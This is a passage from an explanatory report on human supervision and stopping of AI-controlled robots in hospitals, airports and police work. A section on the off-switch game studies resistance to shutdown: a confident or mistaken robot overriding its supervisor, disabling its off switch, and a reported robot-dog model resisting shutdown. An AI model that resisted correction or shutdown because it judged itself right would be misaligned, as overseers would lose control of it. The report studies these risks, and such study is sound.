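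The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others and did not significantly improve on the robot working alone. The 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants waited longer, which gave the robot a chance to recover, and achieved better coverage than the novices or the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8, and intermediates 4.2.

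Experienced supervisors can therefore help, though five experts are too few to show how much. The test involved a risk of wasted time, but not of injury. An expert who gives a stuck robot another 20 seconds to free itself is being efficient, but waiting that long would be dangerous if the robot were pushing against a patient's bed. Hospitals may need to train supervisors to treat these cases differently, and the novices' habit of stepping in early could be better near people.

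### The time budget

Even a skilled supervisor can prevent an injury only if there is time:

noticing + deciding + acting + signal delay < time until harm

The robot also needs time to brake. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes delivery robots at a hospital in Qingdao, China, that carry infusions to the wards at 2 metres per second. At that speed, a robot reaches a person 1.5 metres ahead in 0.75 seconds.

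Driverless cars provide a realistic figure for the signal delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median of 0.15 seconds each way between its cars and its American assistance centres, or 0.3 seconds for the video to arrive and the command to return. If the hospital robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs a metre to stop, so it has to start braking within half a metre, or 0.25 seconds. The signals alone take longer than that, so a remote supervisor could not prevent the contact even if she reacted instantly. A supervisor walking beside the robot would have a quarter of a second to notice, decide and press the button.

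The distance at which a supervisor can still prevent contact follows from the robot's speed v, the signal delay s, the supervisor's own time h and the braking rate a:

distance = v(s + h) + v² / 2a

The table uses the same delay and braking rate. It assumes one second for a supervisor already looking at the right screen and five seconds for one looking at a different screen.

| Robot's speed | Distance needed, supervisor looking | Distance needed, supervisor looking elsewhere |
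|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 0.7 metres | 2.7 metres |
| 1 metre per second | 1.6 metres | 5.6 metres |
| 2 metres per second | 3.6 metres | 11.6 metres |

Slowing a robot down makes its supervisor more useful. If the robot is moving at half a metre per second, an attentive supervisor can protect someone a metre away. At 2 metres per second, she needs a clear view of the 3.6 metres ahead of the robot, which she won't have when a patient steps out of a side room.

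Many robot mistakes leave people much more time to respond. A robot that has parked in front of a fire exit or taken a monitor to the wrong ward may do no harm for several minutes, and a person can easily deal with it. The airport cleaners who drove a stuck robot out of the passengers' way did this kind of supervision well. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would be enough. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. In a hospital, that response has to come from the robot's protective functions.

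### How much a good supervisor adds

Suppose a supervisor has enough time and catches 90% of hazardous events before anyone is hurt. If the robot causes one event per 1,000 hours, she will fail to catch one per 10,000 hours. That is a big improvement, but it falls well short of the rates engineers expect from safety functions. To reduce the rate to one per million hours, she would have to catch 99.9% of events.

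Analysts in the process industries, where the standard IEC 61511 governs safety systems, commonly assume that an operator who responds to an alarm reduces risk about tenfold. The alarm alerts the operator to a known problem, and he has been trained to respond and usually has minutes to do it. A person watching a video feed for unspecified problems probably reduces risk less.

A second supervisor who also catches 90% of mistakes would cut the misses from 10% to 1%, but only if the two fail independently. They won't if they watch the same feed, because neither can see a side corridor outside the camera's view. Each may also pay less attention, assuming the other is watching.

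A hospital can check whether its supervisors catch 90% of faults by staging some. As with tests of the stop command, catching 29 staged faults in a row is good evidence that a supervisor does better than 90%. But the faults must come unannounced during ordinary shifts, since someone who expects a test will pay more attention. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a machine if its failure rate were raised artificially to keep them alert, and staged faults carry a milder version of that risk.

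### One supervisor for many robots

Institutions rarely want to pay one person to watch one robot. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes fleets of delivery robots in hospitals and on college campuses, where a single operator often monitors several robots through side-by-side camera feeds on one screen. Some operators watch continuously, and others wait for an alert.

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. If each robot runs by itself for a time R between calls for help, and each call takes a time C to deal with, then:

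fan-out = R / C + 1

If each robot works for 20 minutes between calls for help and each call takes 2 minutes, one operator can handle 11 robots, a fan-out of 11. After helping one robot, the operator has 20 minutes to help the other ten before the first calls again.

This works only if the robots need help one at a time. Real robots need help at irregular times, so their calls sometimes overlap. Each robot in the example spends 2 minutes out of every 22 getting help, so the chance that it is running normally at any given moment is 10/11. If an operator has ten robots and one of them calls, the chance that the other nine are all running normally is (10/11)⁹, or 42%. The other 58% of the time, at least one other robot is already getting help or waiting for it.

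That calculation ignores queues, which keep robots out of action for longer. The table includes them using the standard mathematics of queues, and assumes that calls come at random, that their lengths vary randomly around 2 minutes, and that the operator answers them in order.

| Robots per operator | Chance that a call has to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 24 seconds |
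| 5 | 35% | 56 seconds |
| 10 | 73% | 3.5 minutes |

An average wait of three and a half minutes is tolerable when a robot cannot find the lift, but not when it is blocking the way to an operating theatre. An operator with a theoretical fan-out of 11 may therefore be able to serve only three or four robots if some of their calls are urgent. None of these figures includes time spent watching for mistakes that the robots don't report, and an operator who is busy with one robot for two minutes isn't watching the others.

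### Advice for driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best-documented comparison. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Waymo replied that it had about 70 such agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

Waymo's agents don't try to watch 43 cars at once, which no one could do. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it might have to drive around, it sends a request, and an agent answers with information or a suggested path. The car's software keeps driving in the meantime and decides whether to use the advice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks, whose assistants cannot steer or brake. He compares the assistants to the dispatchers who advise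 human truckers.

Waymo told a senator that its human agents answer a car's request for help in "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so agents cannot help it avoid a collision, and Waymo says it does not use them for that. Most of the time, the car resolves its question before an agent answers.

An agent who advises a car avoids two of the problems faced by someone who has to watch it. She doesn't have to notice when it needs help, because it sends her a request, and a slow answer should delay the car rather than cause a crash. But she sees only the problems that the car's software flags. If the software misjudges a situation and doesn't flag it, no human checks. An agent who gets a request also has only seconds to understand a scene she hasn't been following, a problem that worried Bainbridge.

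*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes the seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Outsiders can still calculate the most time Waymo's agents could spend on each trip. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time, so the average is at most about 1.8 minutes per trip. The true figure may be far lower, since agents also wait for calls and do other work.

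Signal delays varied between companies. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way and 500 at worst, and Motional reported 300 from the car to the assistant. Waymo's median was 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. For advice, the seconds an agent spends thinking probably matter more than a tenth of a second on the network. Tesla's staff, however, can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

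All the companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office disputes this, citing a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This reversed the usual pattern of automation bias, because the machine acted on a human's mistake. One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate without the number of requests for remote assistance.

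Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. If that comparison is sound, a machine can be much safer than people without anyone watching it continuously, which counts against the idea that safety depends on a supervisor. The result is still consistent with the premise that supervisors can't be relied on to catch mistakes. Waymo evidently accepts that premise, since it built its cars to avoid collisions by themselves.

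### Robots that ask for help

Hospital robots could work the same way and call a person when their software detects uncertainty. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants preferred this to deciding for themselves when to step in, and the preference was strongest among novices. It would spare supervisors hours of watching, but it works only for mistakes that the software flags as uncertain. The airport robot that mistook a gap in a café queue for open floor probably flagged nothing. The EDPS also warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way for it to hand over to a person.

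Checking alarms also takes up supervisors' attention. On the hypothetical figures for the two hospital robots in Texas, a failure detector would raise 13 real alarms a year and about 5,200 false ones. If each took two minutes to check, staff would spend about 174 hours a year on them, or more than 13 hours for each failure caught. After a few weeks, a supervisor could easily get into the habit of dismissing alarms without looking.

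Better methods for deciding when to ask can reduce the number of questions. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses each human answer to correct the AI's judgement in similar situations, recalculates how confident the AI must be to act alone, and sends everything below that threshold to a person. On four datasets, including one from driving and one from robotics, the system needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with.

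Their guarantee limits the average risk of a wrong decision, not the risk in each situation, and it assumes the human is always right. The school-bus case shows why that assumption matters. A system that learns from its supervisor could also repeat her mistake later in similar situations, when she is no longer there to reconsider it.

When one person supervises several machines, each question delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, 2026) studied this with software agents, such as programs that each handle one purchase for the same manager. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on it. They proved that no ranking that considers each agent separately gives the best order for answering, because the best choice depends on all the waiting questions. They also found that an agent with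 other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it is busy.

Their method lowered the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. A hospital could apply the same idea by answering a robot that is blocking a doorway before one that asked earlier which lift to take. But unlike a purchasing program, which can do other work while it waits, a delivery robot with a person in front of it often has to stand there until the answer comes, and it may be in the way in a busy corridor.

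## Whether a robot can always be stopped safely

Stop buttons, supervisors and failure detectors all depend on a halted robot being in a safe state, meaning that it poses no unacceptable danger to the people around it. For example, a delivery robot that stands in a corridor waiting for an answer is not running into anyone. The fourth premise is that a halted robot is not always in a safe state. Its importance depends on how common the exceptions are and whether institutions can avoid them.

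Hospitals have planned for some of these exceptions for years. UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) gave staff at a North Carolina hospital instructions for the TUG, a wheeled delivery robot, as the fleet began to grow from 2 toward 18. In an emergency, staff should both press the red button and push the robot to the side, but never into a stairwell or closet. When a fire alarm goes off, they should make sure no robot is blocking an exit, corridor or doorway.

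### Three ways to stop a machine

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* defines the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the machine in position.

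The result depends on the robot and where it is.

| Situation | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: halt, then cut power | Category 2: halt and keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in an open corridor | Stops, if it has brakes that work without power | Stops more smoothly | Stops and can set off again |
| Walking humanoid | Falls | Stays up only if it reaches a stable posture before the power goes | Stands for as long as its balance software works |
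| Wheeled robot in front of a hospital bed | Blocks the bed until someone moves it | Blocks the bed until someone moves it | Blocks the bed, but can drive aside on command |

Engineers may use only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor maker. That rules out category 2, which looks the most convenient for the humanoid and the bed. The rule presumably exists because category 2 leaves the motors live, so a software fault could make the machine move again.

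Safety engineers treat the stop button as a backup, so a hospital that cites the button to justify using a risky robot is relying on a secondary protection. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the button as a "complementary protective measure" for emergencies. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also treats complementary measures as secondary in its technical manual on industrial robots. Where the initial risk is medium or higher, it wants designers to rely mainly on safe design or on safeguards such as barriers and sensors.

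### Wheeled robots and the hospital bed

A wheeled robot that loses power could coast or roll down a ramp. *Safety functions overview*, from MiR, a Danish maker of wheeled transport robots, describes the usual remedy, in which the emergency stop cuts the power and springs then press the brakes on. Because the springs need no electricity, the brakes work even when the battery is flat. MiR's figures imply that this function fails dangerously about once in 18 million hours. The fourth premise hardly applies to such a robot in an open corridor.

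A stopped robot can be dangerous if it blocks a doorway while two porters are rushing a patient to the operating theatre, because its brakes may prevent them from pushing it away. The *LD-250 Platform User's Guide* says that the LD-250, a wheeled transport robot made by Omron, needs battery power to release its wheel brakes. It also says that only qualified persons should move the robot by hand, which would exclude most porters. By contrast, UNC Health Care expects any member of staff to be able to push the TUG aside.

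Before buying delivery robots, a hospital could stop one in a doorway and time how long a nurse who has never handled one takes to clear the way. It could also have its robots wait before each doorway until the far side is free. Neither measure requires anyone to understand the robot's controller, and together they would prevent most of the cases in which a stopped robot does harm.

Brakes can also prolong an injury. OSHA distinguishes brief contact, after which the person can move away, from contact that traps part of the body between the robot and a fixed object. If a robot has pinned someone against a wall, stopping it with the brakes on may leave the person trapped. MiR's robots have a manual brake-release switch so that people can move them by hand, but someone has to know where the switch is to use it. Stopping a robot that lifts patients would be a harder choice, because cutting power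 to its arms could drop the patient, while locking them would leave the patient in the air.

### Humanoids that fall

The exception normally applies to walking robots. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather ranks stability as the leading safety concern with humanoids.

A supervisor who presses the stop button because a humanoid robot is too close to someone may injure that person, because a robot that loses power can fall over. Suppose a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power while leaning five degrees and topples like a stiff pole. Its head hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). A real humanoid would probably fold at the knees and land more gently, but anyone within 1.7 metres could still be underneath it, and a patient with a walking frame could not get clear in time.

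Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, ran into this problem with a version whose safety controller was outside the robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the robot fell over if communication between the two failed, so the safety equipment had introduced a new danger. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to a controlled halt before the power goes off or when it loses its connection. The company's 2025 announcement on Business Wire lists the computer's safety functions at performance level d.

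Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and has kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers wherever its movement or stability poses a risk. Its next model is meant to share a space with people without barriers, while keeping a safe distance from them. Other makers may have done less. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, telling a trade conference that the humanoid industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability".

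A humanoid, unlike a wheeled robot, also needs its balance software to keep working during a controlled stop, until it reaches a stable posture. In the humanoid described in *CLIFT*, that software is a learned controller. A separate safety computer can order the stop, but unless it can also balance the robot, the stop still depends on the balance software, which may be what failed. If it has failed, the robot will fall even if someone presses the stop button.

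Keeping the power on does not fully solve this either. OSHA describes the category 2 stop on industrial robots as a monitored standstill, in which unexpected movement triggers an immediate stop. A fixed arm can hold still, but a humanoid has to keep shifting its weight to stay upright. If the monitor registered those shifts as a fault and cut the power, the robot would fall. Designers would have to decide how much movement the monitor should allow.

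### Standards for robots that balance

ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They include two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled robots that balance. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early version that national experts were still reviewing.

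Work on the standard began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work. The standard should therefore appear around the middle of 2028. The working group wants to define safety outcomes and let robot makers choose how to achieve them. This could allow a robot to meet the standard by sitting down before its power goes off, or by a method not yet invented.

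Some humanoid robots may be in use before the rules for them are ready. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (October 2026), Koetsier expected humanoids to begin working outside safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls, while few dealt with standards, which lag behind the technology.

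ISO 25785-1 won't cover most public institutions even when it is finished. It applies to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so a humanoid in an airport hall or a science museum isn't covered. For those places, ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed revision of ISO 13482 covers risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, considers this a serious gap.

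China may move faster and make its rules compulsory. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced plans for nine mandatory national standards, including ones on the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. The public has until 9 December to comment. These are proposals to write standards, so it is too early to know how the standards will deal with a robot that falls when it stops.

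Institutions can already choose robots that are stable without power. A hospital that needs heart monitors moved along flat corridors gains little from a robot with legs. Legs are more useful on stairs, but a robot that loses power there is even more dangerous.

### Protection that needs neither the AI nor a supervisor

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that a robot can have protective functions that work whatever its controller does. MiR's robots have laser scanners that monitor a protective field around the machine, whose size depends on the robot's speed. If a scanner detects an unexpected object in the field, the robot stops before reaching it and starts moving again once the field has been clear for two seconds. Another function cuts the power if the robot exceeds its speed limit.

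This works even if nobody predicts or notices the controller's mistake. By MiR's figures, the scanner function fails dangerously about once in 1.4 million hours. UT Southwestern's two Moxi robots together run about 11,400 hours a year, and at that rate a dangerous failure would happen about once in 120 years. This comparison is only illustrative, because Moxi is a different robot.

OSHA describes two ways for robots to share a space with workers. In one, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops if the person gets closer, which causes fewer abrupt halts than stopping at the first detection. In the other, the robot may touch people, but its low weight or sensors in its joints limit force and pressure to levels that should not cause injury. OSHA's manual excludes contact with the face, temples and throat. Hospitals should probably use robots designed to stricter limits, because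 OSHA's are meant for workers, and frail patients bruise or fall more easily.

In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots with learned controllers, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot is working. They explain that safety training for the AI cannot replace these safeguards. A filter for harmful language cannot establish whether a movement is safe, since an instruction with no harmful words may still lead to a dangerous movement.

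Protective functions also work only under certain conditions. MiR promises that a robot will stop inside its protective field only if the load, its centre of gravity and the floor's friction are within specification. On a wet floor with half the usual grip, the braking distance doubles. The robot also switches off its protective fields for some manoeuvres and relies on a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second instead. A safety scanner usually scans a horizontal plane just above the floor, so it may miss a tray, an outstretched arm or an infusion line at waist height.

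A humanoid needs more than a scanner. Agility plans to detect people with software that runs on an Nvidia safety computer, and is helping to write a standard for the use of AI in safety functions. If a learned system detects people, the protection will no longer be fully independent of AI, and the system's makers will have to show how often it misses someone. Even a perfect detector only triggers a stop, and a humanoid has to stop without falling over.

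### Dangers that a scanner cannot detect

A scanner measures distance, but a robot can also cause harm that has nothing to do with distance. For example, a delivery robot could bring one patient's infusion to another while keeping well away from everybody, moving at walking pace and parking exactly where it should. Every protective function would have worked, but the patient could still die, and stopping the robot would not help once a nurse had hung up the bag.

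A patrol robot could similarly mistake a cleaner for a wanted man and report him to the police. Switching off the robot would not withdraw the report, and limiting the robot's force would not help because the danger to him comes from the officers who respond. Having an officer check the picture before anyone responds might help, as might having a nurse scan the patient's wristband before she starts the infusion.

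Those checks are realistic because they give people time. Together, people and protective functions cover much of what either would miss alone. Both can still miss harm that happens quickly and without the robot detecting an obstacle. This could happen if a robot snags an infusion line and pulls the needle out of a patient's arm.

When a robot blocks an exit, its protective function adds to the danger. If it has stopped in a doorway that a crowd is using to leave, people keep entering its protective field, so it stays where it is. If people pass at random at an average of one a second, the average wait for a two-second gap is about 6 seconds. At two a second, it is 27 seconds. Real waits would be longer because each person spends some time in the field. The airport robots' confusing halts were a milder version of the same problem.

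Makers can require human permission before a stopped robot moves again, but the robot then stays where it is until a supervisor is free. Kiwibot's *Emergency Response Plan* (2023), written for small delivery robots on a Maryland university campus, describes a robot that freezes when it detects someone too close and cannot resume until a supervisor has checked the situation. This protects a person who has fallen in front of the wheels, whom the scanner might miss. Kiwibot's supervisors can drive a robot out of the way remotely if the network still works.

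### The off-switch game

A robot that can plan might have a reason to resist being stopped, even if its circuits and brakes work, because it can't finish its job while it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple mathematical model to study when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch alone.

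The model has one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action, such as driving through a ward where there may be an emergency. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person. She knows whether the action would be good, but the robot does not.

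Say the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A perfect supervisor allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by deferring, even though it believes the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly. It is strictly better whenever the robot believes there is some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad.

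People make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula that allows for any rate of error. If the supervisor chooses wrongly with probability e, she blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through, and deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e is 0.4. A robot with these beliefs does better by deferring to a supervisor who is wrong less than 40% of the time and by ignoring one who is wrong more often.

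The 40% threshold is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot estimates that the action is more likely to be good than bad, it should defer exactly when the supervisor is less likely to be wrong than it is. The supervisor's advantage therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Supervisor's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
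|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A supervisor who is right nine times in ten would be worth asking in the top row but not in the bottom row. Skipping the supervisor may be sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. But if the robot is 99% sure and often wrong, the same calculation leads it to override the person who could have corrected it.

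How often a supervisor can err before deferring becomes the worse choice also depends on the stakes. If a bad action causes a loss of 500 instead of 10, as it might when a patient's life is at risk, this threshold rises from 1% to about 34% for the robot that is 99% sure. Even a very confident robot would then have good reason to defer to a fallible human near patients. The threshold falls if stopping is itself harmful. With the original numbers, if halting blocks a hospital bed and causes a loss of 5, deferring is worse than acting when the supervisor errs more than 18% of the time.

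### Objections to the model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot should not always hand over control. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on the dangers of advanced AI, describes an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to one person who decides to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die as a result. Institutions should therefore decide carefully who may stop a machine, especially if other people depend on it.

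Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed for part of their analysis that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues object that neither assumption is natural in many situations. A tired supervisor can make her worst mistake when the most is at stake, and people sometimes process information too slowly. Wängberg and colleagues also point out that a robot that is too uncertain would ask about everything and be of little use.

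Another objection is that the robot may be wrong about the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, cites a result by Carey that a robot with mistaken beliefs about people's rationality or values can resist correction even inside this framework. A robot that wrongly believed its supervisor was careless would see no reason to obey her. The paper also notes a loophole that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

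The model also describes a kind of robot that institutions do not yet use. A vision-language-action model trained on recordings does not calculate the value of staying switched on. Makers could come closer to the game by training the reasoning model that gives the orders to treat a stop command as evidence that its plan was wrong. *The Veto Variable* cites an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance in training could plausibly make acceptance of correction a stable trait. The robot would then not need to reason its way to deference each time.

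In February 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted being shut down. Google DeepMind attributes such behaviour to unclear instructions, based on a test that involved only software. If that is right, clearer instructions would prevent much of it, but a software test cannot establish how a model behaves when it controls a machine.

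A stop button should cut power to the motors through a circuit the model cannot influence, so that it works whatever the model does. For decades, engineers have known how to build this for wheeled robots with spring brakes. On a humanoid, cutting the power could make the robot fall on someone beside it, so a safe stop still depends on software for the last second or two.

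## What has happened in hospitals, police forces, airports and schools

Public institutions have run robots among staff and visitors for years, and their experience helps test the argument. News reports often call any robot an institution gives up a failure, but "failure" can mean four different things. The robot may have injured someone. It may have escaped control by not responding to the orders and limits people set. It may have obeyed its orders but been of little use. Or the institution may have withdrawn it because the public objected or the money ran out.

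These outcomes can overlap. A delivery robot that gets lost has failed at its job and has also escaped control in a small way, because it did not go where it was sent. But a robot can be useless without being dangerous, and voters can reject one that works as intended.

### Security robots

*The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly by 404 Media and the nonprofit newsroom Proof News in August 2026, reports at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Proof News reporters gathered the data by contacting contract holders and searching news articles. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, had won more of the contracts than any other maker and had most of the cancellations. Its best-known robot, the K5, is an egg-shaped machine on wheels with four cameras.

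Some of the most famous mishaps happened on private property. In 2016, a Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot. The company apologised for a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. By that account, the robot reacted to the boy but still hit him. The next year, another Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C. On a private business campus in Tempe, Arizona, a robot from a different company, Daxbot, was mocked after a passer-by filmed himself outwitting it when it told him to leave. None of the three properties answered questions about its contract, and public-records laws generally don't require private clients to do so.

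Public clients have to explain their decisions a little more. Salem, Oregon, put three Daxbots in a downtown parking garage for three months to deter trespassers, and let the trial end in April 2026 for lack of further funding. A police sergeant told reporters that complaints about the garage had since fallen sharply, but he could not tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop.

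### A parking garage, a subway station and an airport

Police in Dublin, Ohio, deployed a person-sized Knightscope robot called DubBot in another parking garage on 25 July 2025, and the city ended the programme on 12 May 2026. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests in those 291 days. Dublin had paid $128,080 for a year of two robots but never deployed the second, which it had intended for a park. The city expects a refund of $60,532, so the trial will have cost $67,548, or about $232 per day of DubBot's service.

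The city said the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". A lack of arrests is weak evidence of failure by itself, because even a good robot could lead to no arrests if the garage had little crime or if the robot scared thieves away. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require counts of thefts in the garage before and during the patrols. Neither possibility suggests that anyone lost control of the robot.

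New York's then-mayor, Eric Adams, announced a K5 robot for the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and praised its price of $9 an hour. The 400-pound robot patrolled for two months from early October with two police officers beside it at all times, according to Sommerfeldt's *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*. Adams suggested the officers were there to stop people vandalising it and promised they would leave after the pilot. In early December the robot went into a storage room in the station, while the city kept paying for a six-month contract.

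City officials had put the price of seven months at about $12,250, which comes to $9 an hour if the robot works a little over six hours a night. Adams had promised patrols from midnight to 6 a.m. If the city paid the full sum and got two months of such patrols, it paid about $33 an hour, not counting the officers' wages. The hourly price may have been higher, because Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* cites a security officer at the station who rarely saw the K5 away from its charger. The robot also had a top speed of 3 miles per hour and could not climb stairs.

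No one seems to have reported an injury during the K5's two months in the subway, but officers always accompanied it, so this is poor evidence that it was safe to leave alone. The officers were protecting the robot from the public, and they could also have stopped it from bothering anyone. During one protest, a dozen officers guarded it behind metal barricades while it was switched off, according to the West Side Spirit opinion column *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start* (2024).

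The city never explained why it didn't renew the contract. Privacy groups had objected to the cameras from the start, and nobody could show an effect on crime, so the reason could have been political or practical. In 2021, the same police department had returned a leased four-legged Spot robot for plainly political reasons, after a public outcry about surveillance. Two years later it brought back several Spots for use in places too dangerous for police officers and firefighters. Nothing in the accounts of either decision suggests that Spot had become harder or easier to control in those two years.

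San Antonio International Airport tried to avoid New York's troubles by keeping its K5 away from the public. Jesus Saenz, the director of airports, wanted the robot to answer door alarms in secured areas, according to San Antonio Report. It would connect whoever set off an alarm with the airport's command centre, where an official would look at their badge. In February 2024 the city council voted 7 to 3 for a five-year contract worth $109,000, beginning with one year at $21,000, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound 'autonomous security robot'* (2024).

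This was about as easy a job as an airport could give a security robot, because the doors stay in the same place, few strangers walk past, and a human makes the decision. But in a one-month test, the robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around. Airport spokesperson Ana Flores told 404 Media that a door alarm would sound and the robot wouldn't respond efficiently. The airport decided against the one-year lease.

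Of the three cities, San Antonio gave the clearest account of what went wrong. Its robot did not reliably get to a door when staff wanted it there, which was both a failure at the job and a mild loss of control. It apparently endangered nobody directly, although a late badge check could matter a great deal if the person at the door had no right to be there. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, said that AI in general can perform "miserably" outside the conditions of its training. That might be why the robot got lost, but the airport's account does not include a cause.

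Poor performance does not always end a programme. The cleaning robots at the European airport got stuck too, but staff could drive them aside and still save time. The San Antonio robot was meant only to save staff from going to the door.

### Moxi from both sides

The hospital record is much larger. By February 2025, Diligent's Moxi robots had made over a million deliveries and ridden 125,000 lifts, by the company's own count in The Robot Report's *Diligent Robotics hits 1M picks with Moxi robot in healthcare settings* (2025). Diligent was then working with 23 health systems. The company gives an average task time of 20 to 26 minutes, so a million deliveries represent between 333,000 and 433,000 hours of work among nurses, patients and visitors. Outsiders cannot use those hours to put a limit on the rate of hazardous events, because the announcement gives no count of such events and the robots'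 software changed over the years. If there had been no hazardous events and the software had stayed the same, the rule of three would put the rate below about one per 111,000 to 144,000 hours.

Diligent also says the robots have saved staff 575,000 hours, or about 35 minutes per delivery, which is longer than the robot takes. Its estimate of 1.5 billion steps saved works out to 1,500 steps per delivery, which a nurse walks in about 15 minutes. Interruptions may take up more of nurses' time than the walking itself, but Diligent does not explain the difference in its announcement.

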